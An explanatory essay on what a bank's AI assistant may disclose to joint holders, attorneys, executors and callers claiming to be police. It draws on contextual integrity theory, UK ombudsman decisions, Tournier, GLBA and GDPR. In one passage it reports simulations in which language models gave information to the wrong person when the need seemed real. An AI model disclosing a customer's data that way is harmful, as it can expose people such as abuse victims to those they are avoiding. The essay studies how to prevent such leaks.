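# What a customer-facing AI may tell whom about joint, delegated and inherited accounts

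## The people on an account and the decision the AI must make

Banks increasingly let customers ask an AI system, rather than a member of staff, about their money. A customer-facing AI is a language-model system that talks to a firm's customers by text or voice and can look up or change their records. Many of those records concern several people. Couples share current accounts, adult children pay a parent's bills, executors close the accounts of people who have died, and some customers share an account with someone who controls them. Whenever one of these people asks a question, the system must make a disclosure decision, which means choosing whether to give all of the requested information, part of it or none, and how to word the answer.

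Suppose Ben holds a joint current account with Ana. He calls his bank and asks its AI assistant whether she has changed her address.

She has, because she has moved out. Ben may want to forward her post, or he may want to find her against her wishes, and he would ask the same question either way. UK customers who cannot settle a dispute with their bank can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which publishes its decisions. In one decision, *DRN-4953487*, a customer, Mrs R, had separated from a husband who she said had abused her financially and emotionally. In August 2023 she called Virgin Money and changed her correspondence address. She described her distress that her ex-husband had learned where she lived, though he had not contacted her by the time of the decision.

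### Customers and those who act for them

Ana also has a savings account in her own name. She holds a power of attorney for her father, Daniel, which is a legal document that lets her act for him. Daniel later dies, having named Ana's brother Marco as his executor. The four are fictional, but together they fill most of the roles that a bank's assistant encounters.

| Role | Customer, or acting for one? | Example |
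|---|---|---|
| Joint holder | A customer, as is every other holder | Ana and Ben on the current account |
| Authorised card user | Acts for the holder, within what the card allows | A carer who shops for Daniel with a second card |
| Attorney | Acts for the customer under a power of attorney | Ana for Daniel, while he lives |
| Executor | Acts for the dead customer's estate | Marco, after Daniel's death |
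| Relative | Neither, however close | Marco, while Daniel lives |
| Adviser | Acts for the customer, as far as the customer's permission goes | An accountant whom Ben has asked the bank to deal with |
| Software agent | Acts for the customer, within the access the customer grants | A budgeting program that Ana has connected to her savings |

A delegate is a person or program that may act on someone else's account, within limits. Card users, attorneys, advisers and software agents (including customers' own AI agents) are delegates. An executor is a personal representative, someone with legal authority over a dead person's estate.

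A person can have a different role on each account. Ana is a customer on two accounts and an attorney on her father's accounts, and when he dies, her role on his accounts changes from attorney to relative. After an assistant has recognised Ana, it still has to work out which role she has on the account she is asking about.

Joint holders have the widest claim to information. When Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, announced its joint account, it described the account as fully owned by two people, who both get notifications of every transaction and can each search for what the other has spent. Ben can expect to know a great deal about the current account, but whether he can expect to know where Ana lives is a separate question.

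### From question to answer

A disclosure decision has six steps: verify who is asking, establish their authority, determine which facts that authority covers, look for circumstances that change the answer, choose the words, and record the decision.

Verification means establishing that the caller is Ben. If he speaks to the assistant through the bank's app, his login largely establishes this. On an ordinary phone line the assistant needs other proof, which an impostor may be able to supply. Even sound verification covers only the person speaking, and somebody else may be listening. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3720368*, Mrs A had told NatWest that she did not want her ex-partner to know where she was living. A branch later phoned her and asked for her current address, among other things. By her account, she answered and then realised that her ex-partner was in the background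 at the branch.

After confirming that the caller is Ben, the assistant must still check what he is authorized to learn, which depends on his role on each account. He is a joint holder of the current account but has no role on Ana's savings account.

The AI must next decide what information Ben's role covers. It helps to separate account data (facts about the shared account, such as its balance and transactions) from personal data about one holder (such as an address, a sole account or a conversation with the bank). This is only a working division, since data protection law counts both as personal data when they identify someone. Ben's role covers the account data. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5877055*, a customer complained of a data breach after an HSBC error gave her husband access to bank statements. The ombudsman found no breach, because the husband was a joint holder of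 the account and already had a right to see them. Ana's address is personal data about one holder, and Ben's role does not entitle him to it.

Ana may have told the bank that Ben can have her new address, or that he must never get it, and either instruction could change the answer. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), reprimanded Charnwood Borough Council for sending a letter with a domestic abuse victim's new address to the home she had previously shared. It urged other organisations to put alerts on files where staff need to take particular care, and to have a proper process for address changes. An alert on Ana's record would give the bank reason to check every other way her address might reach Ben. The lack of an alert proves little, since Ana may not have told the bank anything, so the ordinary answer to Ben has to be safe without one.

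An assistant can correctly decide to withhold a fact and still reveal it through its wording. If it tells Ben that Ana has moved but that it cannot give out her new address, it has answered his question. If it says "no change" whenever an address is the same as before and "I can't discuss that" whenever it is different, anyone who has noticed the pattern can tell what the refusal means. Both replies are indirect disclosure, which is revealing a fact through a refusal, a correction, a notification or a changed screen. A flat "no" would hide the move, but only by deceiving Ben, who is also the bank's customer. The assistant can avoid both problems with a reply that would be the same, word for word, whether or not Ana had moved. It might say that it discusses contact details only with the person they belong to, and offer to check the address it holds for Ben or to go through the joint account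 with him. The assistant's actions need the same care, because transferring callers to a specialist team only when the other holder's record has an abuse alert would reveal the alert.

Finally, the bank records who asked for what, on which authority, what the assistant looked up and how it replied. If Ana complains, staff can reconstruct the call. The record can also reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show, such as Ben asking for the address on Monday, for Ana's usual branch on Wednesday and for the location of her last cash withdrawal at the weekend. The bank must store the record where Ben cannot read it.

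### Leak and over-refusal

A leak occurs when the assistant gives someone a fact they should not have. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the assistant withholds information that the person asking has a right to. Identifying a leak requires a standard for how information should flow. Contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on information moving by the norms of the setting it came from, provides one.

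The harm from a leak can be severe and can happen more than once. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3322888*, a bank put Mr C's address on monthly account statements that his former partner received. She harassed him and his new family. They moved, and the statements then gave her the new address as well. These were routine mailings, with no attack or language model involved. The bank had known the nature of the relationship, and the ombudsman wrote that it "effectively became an enabler". Outside banking, the ICO (2023) reported that it had reprimanded seven organisations since June 2022 over data breaches that affected victims of domestic abuse. In four cases an organisation had revealed a victim's safe address to the alleged abuser, and one family had to move into emergency accommodation immediately.

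Over-refusal can do serious harm, though it tends to leave less evidence, because a customer who gets nothing has no misdirected letter to show a regulator. Miss R, whose complaint is the subject of the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6062532*, left an abusive relationship in 2019 and tried to come off the joint account. Barclays told her that she would have to visit a branch with her ex-partner. Around 2020 he could see her address in the joint account's app, and he went there. Barclays had refused her a service rather than information, but the case shows that refusal is not always the safe choice, because a rule that presumably existed to protect both holders left one of them exposed. Withholding information can also cause more ordinary harm. If the assistant became so cautious after Ben's question that it would not read him the direct debits due from the joint account, he could miss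 a mortgage payment.

### One system, several customers

A personal assistant with one user protects privacy mostly by keeping other people out, since it can share nearly everything in the user's own records with that user. A bank's assistant may serve Ana in the morning and Ben in the afternoon. Both have logged in properly, and the bank owes duties to both. Within one conversation, the assistant may tell Ben the balance but not Ana's address, so stricter login checks would not protect her address from him.

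Linked records make the decision harder. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4109983*, Miss H contacted Barclays to update her address without knowing that her profile was linked to a family member's. Barclays then sent that relative correspondence showing her new address. SBS's *Services Australia to compensate domestic violence victim after sharing her new address* reports a similar failure. Services Australia, a government agency, knew that the woman had separated from her partner and had an AVO, a court order for her protection. It did not separate their records, and an update to his online account gave him her new address.

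Banks are meanwhile working towards more connected records. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* describes a future "complete customer memory" that connects digital and physical banking. For someone with a joint account, this memory would include things that one holder told the bank about the other. The bank would have to keep its memory of each holder separate, even where they share their money.

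### How an assistant reads the records

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it has no connection of its own to a bank's database. To let it answer questions about an account, engineers give it a list of tools, which are functions in the bank's software. The list gives each tool's name, description and required inputs, such as an account number and a range of dates. When the model needs a record to answer a question, it writes a request for one of these functions. Ordinary software runs the request against the database and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its reply or makes another request.

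The risk of a wrongful disclosure depends heavily on how much data the function returns. Suppose Ben asks whether his statements go out by post, and the function returns the full profile of every account holder. Ana's new address is now in the model's working text, and only the model's judgment keeps it from Ben. If the function returns only Ben's profile, the model doesn't have Ana's address to disclose. The software that limits the data in this way is called an access gate. It runs outside the model and controls which records the model can read or release.

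Starling Bank's *How Starling uses AI* describes one feature whose AI has no access to the customer's spending history and another whose AI reads account and transaction data. The first, Spending Intelligence, answers questions about a customer's spending. The AI works out what the customer is asking, and the bank then finds the answer. The second, Starling Assistant, has access only for the duration of the task, but it can read more data than the customer's instruction covered because Starling built it to fetch what it needs, such as the type of account, without being told.

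### What banks' assistants do in late 2026

Starling Assistant can also act on the account, such as by setting up savings transfers. According to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026), it runs on Google's Gemini model, customers must opt in, and the March launch covered personal current accounts, with joint accounts "following soon". Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) announces the August extension to business customers but does not mention joint accounts.

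Cora, the assistant used by NatWest Group's banks, is closer to the one in Ben's call. NatWest's *What is Cora?* says it can update a customer's address once they have logged in. Royal Bank of Scotland, also in the group, says that changing personal details is one of Cora's most popular uses and that it can search a customer's transactions. Ana may well have given her new address to the same assistant that Ben is now asking. NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI* reports that Cora had 12.9 million retail conversations in 2025. By the end of that year, generative AI powered 21 of its customer journeys, up from four. Selected customers are testing a newer feature for questions about spending.

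The largest of these services is Bank of America's assistant, Erica. Bank of America (2026) reported that 20.6 million people used it nearly 700 million times in 2025. The bank's *Erica®, your virtual financial assistant, is here for you* explains that Erica uses no large language model and selects each response from a pre-defined set. That limits what Erica can discuss, but staff can review the available answers in advance, which nobody can do for every sentence a language model might write.

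All of these banks have staff who can take over from the AI. Erica can connect customers to a specialist when it has no good answer. Ulster Bank's *How do I use 24/7 Messaging?* states that Cora will likewise transfer customers to a messaging colleague or offer them a phone call. Revolut's assistant draws on spending data, plan details and the customer's registered address. Revolut redirects customers to a live agent when the assistant cannot answer or when the company thinks they need more help. It also asks customers to take sensitive topics to a live agent, and Starling Bank tells its customers not to use its AI features for sensitive personal matters.

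Most of these arrangements could miss Ben's question. The assistant may have an answer ready, so it has no reason to give up. Ben may not think the matter is sensitive, and Ana, who might, is not on the call.

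## How contextual integrity judges a disclosure

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a law review article about surveillance in public places. Existing theories handled that subject badly because many of them relied on a line between public and private, and a person walking down a street is in public. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres with their own standards of justice. She argued that each setting also has its own standards for information, and that privacy is intact as long as people follow them. For example, patients tell doctors things that they would not tell an employer, and the doctor may pass some of them to a specialist.

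### The five parameters

Five parameters describe any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). When Ben asks for Ana's address, the sender is the bank, the recipient is Ben as a joint holder, the subject is Ana, and the type is a home address. The transmission principle is confidence, because Ana gave the bank her address so that it could write to her. Datta, Blocki and colleagues give other examples of transmission principles in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, including consent, notice to the subject, and reciprocity, where information must pass in both directions.

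In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum argues that nobody can tell whether a practice respects privacy without specifying all five parameters. For example, when officials put court records online, readers no longer have to go to the courthouse. Comparing the parameters before and after reveals this change, even though officials can say that nothing has changed because the records were always public.

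Joint accounts have gone through a similar change. Ben could always find Ana's card payments on a monthly paper statement. An app that notifies him as she pays sends the same type of information about the same person to the same recipient, but the information arrives immediately, and he may learn which shop she is standing in.

### Why secrecy and control are poor standards

Older definitions treat privacy as limited access or as control. Ruth Gavison defined it as a limitation of others' access to an individual, and Charles Fried as "the control we have over information about ourselves" (both quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). Nissenbaum rejects both approaches in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. In a passage reproduced by Internet2, a US research network, she writes that people care most about information flowing appropriately, not simply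 about restricting it.

Nissenbaum thinks people give up no privacy when their information is shared according to the norms of the setting, as when tenants show landlords their finances or taxpayers report their earnings. In the same way, Ben can see the joint balance without reducing Ana's privacy. If privacy meant secrecy, everything he learned about the account would reduce it, and the bank would have to weigh her loss against his convenience.

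Control is a poor standard for a joint account because both holders can claim it. If Ana had complete control over facts about herself, she could stop Ben from seeing how she had spent their money. Nissenbaum's own criticism, in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), is that people cannot understand everything relevant to their choice when a website asks for their consent, so consent needs background norms that limit what the website may do. The terms Ana accepted when she opened the account with Ben can hardly settle who may know where she lives after she leaves him.

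### Writing the norms as logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into formal logic, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. Their norms are either positive or negative. A positive norm allows a flow *if* some condition holds, and a negative norm allows it *only if* some condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, used the same scheme to write out the disclosure rules in two US laws, HIPAA for health records and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) for financial ones. A flow complies when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

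```
maysend(p1, p2, m) = (P1 or P2 or ...) and (N1 and N2 and ...)
```

Here p1 is the sender, p2 is the recipient and m is the message. Each P is the condition in a positive norm, and each N is the condition in a negative norm. The system complies with the norms if maysend is true of every message anyone sends.

Two norms are enough to show how this works for Ana and Ben:

- **Positive:** the bank may tell person r a fact f if r holds account a and f appears on the statements of a.
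- **Negative:** the bank may tell r the address of person s only if r is s, or s has agreed that r may have it and has not since withdrawn that agreement.

```
P1: holds(r, a) and on_statement(f, a)
N1: if address(f, s), then r = s or agreed(s, r, f)
```

Ben asks for the joint balance. He holds the account and the balance is on its statements, so P1 is true. N1 is also true because it restricts only addresses, so the assistant may answer. N1 is also true for Ana's savings balance, but no positive norm permits the bank to give it to Ben, so the assistant must withhold it.

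Disclosing her address violates N1 because she has not agreed to it. N1 would still forbid it even if the bank printed the address on the joint statements, where P1 would allow it, because a negative norm overrides any number of positive ones. Mr C's former partner learned his address from account statements, and checking the statements this way before printing them would have prevented that.

Real rules need exceptions. An attorney acting for Ana needs her own positive norm, and N1 needs a clause for people who act for s. The software must also check roles at the time of each message, because roles can change, as Ana's does when Daniel dies.

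People can withdraw consent, so whether a message is allowed can depend on the order of events. The logic therefore evaluates each message against a trace, a history of what people have done and what they know. Norms can also create future duties, such as the annual privacy notice that GLBA requires financial institutions to send their customers. A trace would also let the bank judge each of Ben's questions in light of his earlier ones. *Contextual Integrity in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 12 studies, found that research on language models has largely left out traces and the rules for combining norms.

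The logic has limits in a conversational system. It tests the facts that a message contains, so a refusal that mentions Ana's "new" address would satisfy N1. To catch that indirect disclosure, whoever writes the norms must also list "Ana has moved" as a protected fact. Software also cannot look up why Ben is asking. Datta and colleagues class purposes and beliefs as subjective conditions, which people have to check. Such conditions are a minority in the US banking law, where DeYoung and colleagues estimated that a system could enforce 12 of the 15 clauses with little or no auditing of individual messages. They also caution that a "norm" in their logic is a legal clause written in symbols, which may not match what society thinks appropriate.

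### Six facts and four recipients

The table below applies the five parameters to six facts a bank might hold about Ana. It leaves out legal duties, which can change some of the answers. In this example, Ana has appointed a friend as her own attorney for financial matters. Daniel has died, and Marco is calling as his executor. The last caller gives a name, a police rank and a badge number, none of which the bank has confirmed.

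| Fact | Ben | Ana's attorney | Marco, after Daniel's death | Caller claiming to be the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint balance | Yes. The account is his too. | Yes. The attorney stands in Ana's place on the account. | No. Daniel had no share in this account. | No. A real investigation can send the bank a formal request. |
| Ana's card payment from the joint account | Yes, as a line on the shared statement. The time and place are harder to justify. | Yes. Managing her money includes checking what left the account. | No. His role covers payments from Daniel's accounts. | No. The name of a shop can show where Ana goes. |
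| Ana's new address | No. It concerns her alone, and she has not agreed. | Yes, if the task needs it, such as replacing her card. | No. The bank can offer to forward a letter about the estate. | No. Anyone trying to find Ana could make this call. |
| Her savings balance | No. He has no role on that account. | Yes, if the power covers that account. | No. The money is hers and not part of the estate. | No. A fraudster could quote the figure to win Ana's trust. |
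| The fact that she called | No. Her conversations with the bank are her own. | Yes, if she called about business the attorney handles. | No, unless she called as Daniel's attorney, about his accounts. | No. A yes would confirm that she banks here. |
| A safety note on her record | No, and he must not learn whether one exists. | Only if Ana has agreed. The note may be about the attorney. | No. He could mention it to Ben without meaning harm. | No. In an emergency, staff can ring the force on its public number. |

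Marco's column shows that a role on one account counts for little on another. He may have full authority over Daniel's money and still have no claim to any of these facts about his sister. If he asked about a payment Ana made from Daniel's account while she was Daniel's attorney, the information type would be the same, but the answer would change because the subject and Marco's role would be different.

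Police requests for phone records show how a transmission principle works. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that the law lets investigators obtain these records only after they have met a certain burden. A real officer who just phones and asks has not met that condition, and an impostor has no claim to the records, however plausible the reason. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse when the story is good: whether the situation calls for the information, and whether this person is entitled to receive it. A shop needs a buyer's delivery address once an order exists, but its marketing team is still not entitled to it. In the paper's simulations, language models in the role of information holder sometimes gave the information to the wrong person when the need was real.

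### Facts about two people

Ana's card payment is information about both her and Ben. Ben can learn from it what happened to money he owns and where Ana was. The five parameters include the subject, but they provide no rule for cases where two subjects want different things.

Researchers call the wider problem interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, describes two sources of it. Some records, such as group photos, involve several people directly. Other facts are correlated, so a fact about one person reveals something about another. If Ana is staying with Marco, for instance, the bank could reveal where she is staying by disclosing his address, without opening her record.

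*IDP-Bench* adds "secondary subjects" to the five parameters, so that a system has to name everyone a disclosure would affect. This would help an assistant notice Ana's interest in the payment, but not decide what to do about it. Every scenario in the test describes a violation, so the correct answer is always that sharing is inappropriate. An assistant that applied that answer to a joint account would refuse to show either holder their own statements.

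A bank can do better by disclosing only some details of a payment. Ben needs the amount and date to manage the account, but the shop's branch and the exact minute of the payment mostly reveal Ana's movements. The drawback of withholding details is that Ben may need the shop's name to recognise a fraudulent payment.

### Marriage and banking at once

Ben might say he is asking as a husband. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, observes that marriage often has a strong norm of openness between spouses, along with confidentiality towards everyone else. Ben should get Ana's address under that norm, but not under a bank's duty of confidence. Diamantis argues that the theory has no neutral way to choose between rival descriptions of a setting. For example, Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, but Google could describe its users as consumers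 of its services or as the product it offers to advertisers.

Contexts can compete and people often disagree, according to a summary of Tschantz and Nissenbaum's project posted on CPS-VO, a site for research on secure systems. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023), they reported progress on deriving norms from a context's purpose, but wanted more work on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

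The conflict over Ana's address is easier to resolve than it looks, because the sender is the bank, which is not part of the marriage and knows the address only because Ana is its customer. If openness in marriage requires anyone to tell Ben where Ana lives, it requires Ana to do so, and she can weigh that against her reasons for leaving.

This argument doesn't settle the case of the card payment. Banks offer joint accounts to couples so that they can run a household together, and seeing each other's spending is part of the product. To that extent, the norms of the marriage have become norms of the account. When the couple separates, the account may keep operating on assumptions that no longer fit them.

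### Consent under pressure

Suppose Ana rings the bank and says that Ben may have her address. The condition in N1 is now true, and if a positive norm covers facts that a customer has agreed to share, the disclosure complies. The bank's records would look the same if Ben had been standing beside her and telling her what to say.

The bank could require that consent be freely given. But software cannot check this against a database, so a member of staff or a model would have to assess Ana's situation, often from very little evidence. Nissenbaum's criticism of consent forms also applies here, because a correctly followed procedure can still produce a flow that the setting's norms should forbid.

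Wrongly giving Ben Ana's address is worse than wrongly withholding it, because nobody can take the address back once he has it. If the bank refuses to pass it on and Ana is willing to share it, she can easily text it to him herself. The bank therefore has good reason not to relay home addresses between joint holders, even with apparent consent. The same reasoning would be wrong for an attorney or an adviser, whose work may depend on the bank acting on the customer's permission.

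### The objection from custom

Judging information flows by established norms seems to mean approving of whatever people are used to. Suppose banks have printed each holder's address on joint statements for decades, and most couples never notice because they live together. When Ana moves out, the statements show Ben her new address, and a test based on custom would allow it.

Diamantis fears that this effect would grow over time if courts adopted the theory. A harmful practice that survives one legal challenge can become part of the background judges use to assess the next. He also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the needs of vulnerable people. Ana's case supports their argument, since a norm that suits most couples can be dangerous for someone leaving an abusive partner.

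Nissenbaum replies that custom has only a presumption in its favour, which good reasons can defeat. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set out the current procedure in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. An analyst describes the flow, compares it with the norms of the setting and finds that it conforms, that it breaches a norm, or that no norm covers it. If it breaches a norm or no norm covers it, the analyst evaluates it in three layers. The first covers benefits, costs, risks and shifts in power among the people affected. The second covers moral and political principles such as autonomy and fairness. The third covers the practice's effect on the purposes and values of the setting. Nissenbaum (2019) calls these purposes and values the very essence of the setting and says she had not emphasised them enough before.

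The procedure has a gap because it ends without evaluation when a flow conforms to existing norms. The old custom of printing addresses would therefore never reach the three layers. Nissenbaum's 2019 definition counts only *legitimate* norms, so a critic can still argue that a norm which exposes people to violence is not legitimate. An AI assistant may also trigger the evaluation because it is new. A norm that developed for monthly statements does not obviously cover a system that will answer questions about another person at any hour.

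Diamantis also objects that the values in the evaluation conflict and that the theory does not rank them. He is right about the ranking, and two careful people could disagree about a difficult case. His main concern is companies that can outspend individuals in court. Ana and Ben are more evenly matched, although the bank writes the norms for both of them and may favour those that are cheapest to apply.

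### An answer for Ana and Ben

The lack of a ranking matters only when the layers support different answers, and for Ana's address they all support the same one. Ana may be less safe if Ben has her address, and he can deal with her post without it by asking her or returning it to the sender. The disclosure would give him power over her and take away her freedom to decide who knows where she lives. It would also damage banking, because customers who expect a bank to pass on their addresses will give it false ones, and their cards and fraud warnings will go astray. The bank should therefore withhold the address, and it doesn't need to decide whether Ben is dangerous.

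The layers also agree that Ben should see the joint balance, because he needs it to manage the money. They agree that he should not see Ana's savings, because he has no comparable need and she has a clear interest in keeping her own money separate.

When Ana pays by card from the joint account, Ben has a real interest in knowing where shared money went, but Ana has an interest in not being tracked through her purchases, and the account exists to benefit both of them. Contextual integrity rules out both hiding the payment from Ben entirely and sending him a live report of her movements. Several defensible designs remain, such as delaying the notification or showing the shop's name without its branch, and the bank has to choose one.

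## What confidentiality law permits a bank to say

The law also limits how much of Ana's card payment a bank may show Ben. The main rule in England comes from a case about a century ago, in which a salesman's cheque ended up with a bookmaker.

### The bookmaker's cheque

The law report of the Court of Appeal case *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924) says that Mr Tournier had an account at the bank's Moorgate Street branch. In March 1922 he was overdrawn by a little over £9. He agreed to repay £1 a week but stopped after three payments. In June he joined Kenyon & Co. as a travelling salesman on a three-month agreement.

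Soon afterwards another customer of the branch made out a cheque to Tournier for £45. He signed it over to someone else instead of paying it into his account. When the cheque came back to the branch for payment, the manager, Mr Fennell, asked the other bank who had received the money and learned that it was a bookmaker. Fennell then telephoned Kenyon & Co., asked for Tournier's private address, and told two directors that Tournier owed the bank money, had not answered its letters and seemed to have passed a cheque to a bookmaker. The company did not renew Tournier's employment.

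Tournier sued for slander and for breach of an implied promise of secrecy. The jury decided that Fennell had spoken on "a reasonable and proper occasion" and that his words had caused no actual damage, so the bank won. The June 1923 newspaper report *Banking Transaction* describes the controversy that followed over whether bank officials could disclose customers' affairs. The clearing banks responded that their bond of secrecy had not changed. That December the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, according to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Banking Secrecy*.

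The judges in Tournier's case held that a bank's duty of secrecy has four exceptions, rejecting his argument that the duty was absolute. A bank may disclose information when the law compels it to, when it has a duty to the public to do so, when its own interests require it, or when the customer consents.

This duty is an unwritten term of the contract. The legal scholar Dora Neo explains in *A Conceptual Overview of Bank Secrecy* that the court would add such a term only if it was so obviously necessary that both sides must have intended it. One of the judges, Lord Justice Atkin, was satisfied that a bank would have said yes "without hesitation" if a new customer had asked whether it owed them secrecy. The duty is therefore based on what banks and customers expect of each other, much as contextual integrity is based on the norms of a setting.

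### What the duty covers

The duty covers the state of the customer's account, the transactions on it, and other information about the customer that the bank acquires through keeping the account. The judges disagreed about how much further it goes. Fennell had learned about the bookmaker by tracing another customer's cheque, not from Tournier's account. Lord Justice Scrutton thought the bank had breached its duty only to the customer who wrote the cheque. The other two judges held that the bank had also breached its duty to Tournier, because it had learned the fact as a banker while he was a customer.

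The majority's view limits what an assistant that remembers conversations may repeat. Suppose Ben mentions, while asking about a loan, that Ana has been seeing a debt adviser. The bank has learned this as Ana's banker, though from Ben. On the majority's reasoning, it owes Ana a duty of confidence about it, and the assistant should not repeat it to Marco.

The duty protects against disclosure to third persons, and whether Ben is one depends on the account. He is a party to the contract for the joint account, so showing him its statements discloses nothing to a third person. He is not a party to the contract for Ana's savings account, so for that account he is a third person, as Tournier's employer was.

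A bank's duty of confidentiality continues after its contract with the customer ends, as Tyree notes in *Does Tournier apply to building societies?*, so closing an account does not release the bank. People who were never customers may have some protection too. Neo describes a separate duty of confidence that can arise without a contract when someone receives information in circumstances that show it is confidential. For example, Marco may bank elsewhere, but he might have to send the bank his passport and home address when he registers as Daniel's executor. The bank could hardly share those freely.

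### Consent, the bank's interests and public duty

Express consent extends only as far as the customer intended. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which uses the same four exceptions, gives the example of a customer who agrees to disclosure about one account. The bank breaches its duty if it also releases information about the customer's other accounts.

Implied consent is much harder to establish. In *A Bank's Duty of Confidentiality*, the barrister Ian McDonald (2026) cites *Turner v Royal Bank of Scotland* (1999), which concerned banks' long-standing practice of giving one another references on their customers' finances. The Court of Appeal refused to treat that practice as customers' consent. The same reasoning would weaken an argument that Ana agreed to share her new address because banks have always printed addresses on joint statements.

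A bank's own interests can justify disclosure, for example when it sues a customer over an overdraft. McDonald reports that courts have been sceptical of attempts to stretch this exception, including one to justify passing confidential information around a banking group to protect against default. He thinks the exception is unlikely to help a bank that only wants to improve its commercial position. A bank could not defend a leak to Ben by saying that a fuller answer kept him happy or ended the call sooner.

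Banks still make Fennell's mistake of contacting a customer's employer. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme describes a customer, Leon, who fell behind on his credit card payments while living overseas. His bank contacted his employer, and the scheme classes that as a breach of privacy.

The exception for public duty covers danger to the state and the protection of the public from crime. In another of the scheme's cases, police asked a bank for the transaction statements of a man who had skipped bail, so that they could find and arrest him. The scheme concluded that the bank had valid grounds to provide them. Somebody at the bank had to weigh the man's privacy against the public interest. A customer-facing AI is badly placed to do that mid-conversation, so it should pass any such request to staff.

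### The growth of compelled disclosure

In 1924 few statutes obliged banks to reveal confidential information. McDonald's most prominent example is an 1879 Act about using bankers' books as evidence. He counts dozens of relevant instruments today, many of them passed to fight terrorism or in response to the financial crisis. Some require a bank to answer an order or a formal request. Others require it to report information on its own initiative, with serious penalties if it doesn't. The bank may have to keep such a report secret from the customer.

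Courts can also compel disclosure. A bank involved in a civil case must disclose documents under the court's rules, and a *Norwich Pharmacal* order can require a bank to provide information, often to help someone identify a wrongdoer or prepare a claim.

McDonald concludes that this exception has not become the rule, although it often dominates the daily work of banking confidentiality. Disclosure is still unlawful unless an exception applies, and each statute authorises it only for a defined purpose. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, for instance, requires a bank to disclose when it knows or suspects money laundering, but gives it no general permission to share what it knows.

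Neo prefers to describe compelled disclosure as a separate duty rather than an exception to secrecy, because a bank under compulsion has no choice. McDonald advises banks to identify the exact legal basis for a request, provide only what it requires, redact the rest and record their reasons. Trained staff can do this outside the chat.

### The American rule

US federal law starts from a more permissive position. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, as it appears in the US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2017), declares that financial institutions have a continuing obligation to respect their customers' privacy. But its main rule allows a bank to give a customer's nonpublic personal information to an unaffiliated third party if it has first told the customer that it might do so and given them a chance to opt out. The bank may go ahead if the customer does nothing, whereas under *Tournier* a customer's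 silence would not normally be enough.

The Act then lists disclosures that the notice and opt-out rules "shall not prohibit". Two entries in the list, at 15 USC 6802(e), matter most for shared accounts:

- **Interest:** disclosure to people who hold "a legal or beneficial interest relating to the consumer". Ben legally owns the joint account with Ana. A beneficial interest is a right to benefit from property that somebody else holds, as the beneficiary of a trust has.
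- **Representation:** disclosure to people "acting in a fiduciary or representative capacity on behalf of the consumer". A fiduciary must act in another person's interests, as Ana must when she uses her power of attorney for Daniel.

Regulation P, the detailed rules under the Act, repeats both entries at 12 CFR 1016.15. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1016.15 Other exceptions to notice and opt out requirements* also allows disclosure with the customer's consent, unless the customer has revoked it. *§ 1016.14 Exceptions to notice and opt out requirements* covers disclosures made in connection with servicing the account or needed to carry out a transaction the customer has requested. Much of an assistant's ordinary work would fall under that section. A representative may also count as the customer, because 15 USC 6809(9) defines "consumer" to include an individual's legal representative.

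These exceptions permit a bank to disclose information without notice or an opt-out, but do not require it to. If a bank refused to tell an executor about a dead customer's accounts, the executor could not win by citing 6802(e) alone. They would need another law, such as a state's estate law, that gave them a right to the information. In the logical notation used earlier, the exception relaxes a negative norm, so the formula determines only what the bank may send.

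The exceptions are also wide, because the words "relating to the consumer" do not limit the disclosure to the account in which the other person has an interest. Read literally, they might let a bank tell Ben about Ana's savings without notice because he has a legal interest in a different account with her.

Other law can still protect Ana. Neo cites *Peterson v. Idaho First National Bank* (1961), in which an American court found an implied contractual duty similar to the one in *Tournier*. The customer also sued for invasion of privacy and lost, because the bank had not made the information public. A privacy claim by Ana would face the same obstacle if the bank gave her address only to Ben, even though he is the one person she wants to keep it from.

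### What data protection law adds

The *Tournier* duty concerns what a bank reveals to outsiders. Data protection law also governs what the bank does with personal information inside its own systems. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shares its main principles with the EU version, and McDonald describes it as a further restriction on top of the duty of confidence.

Four of its requirements are directly relevant to Ana and Ben. A bank needs a *lawful basis* for each use of personal data, such as consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. *Purpose limitation* means the bank must collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Ana did not give the bank her address to help Ben find her. *Data minimisation* means using no more data than the purpose needs, and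 *security* means protecting the data from unauthorised access or disclosure.

Data minimisation applies before the assistant says anything. If a function loads both holders' full profiles to answer Ben's question about his own post, the bank can meet its duty of confidence to Ana under *Tournier* by not disclosing her address, but it has still processed that address unnecessarily.

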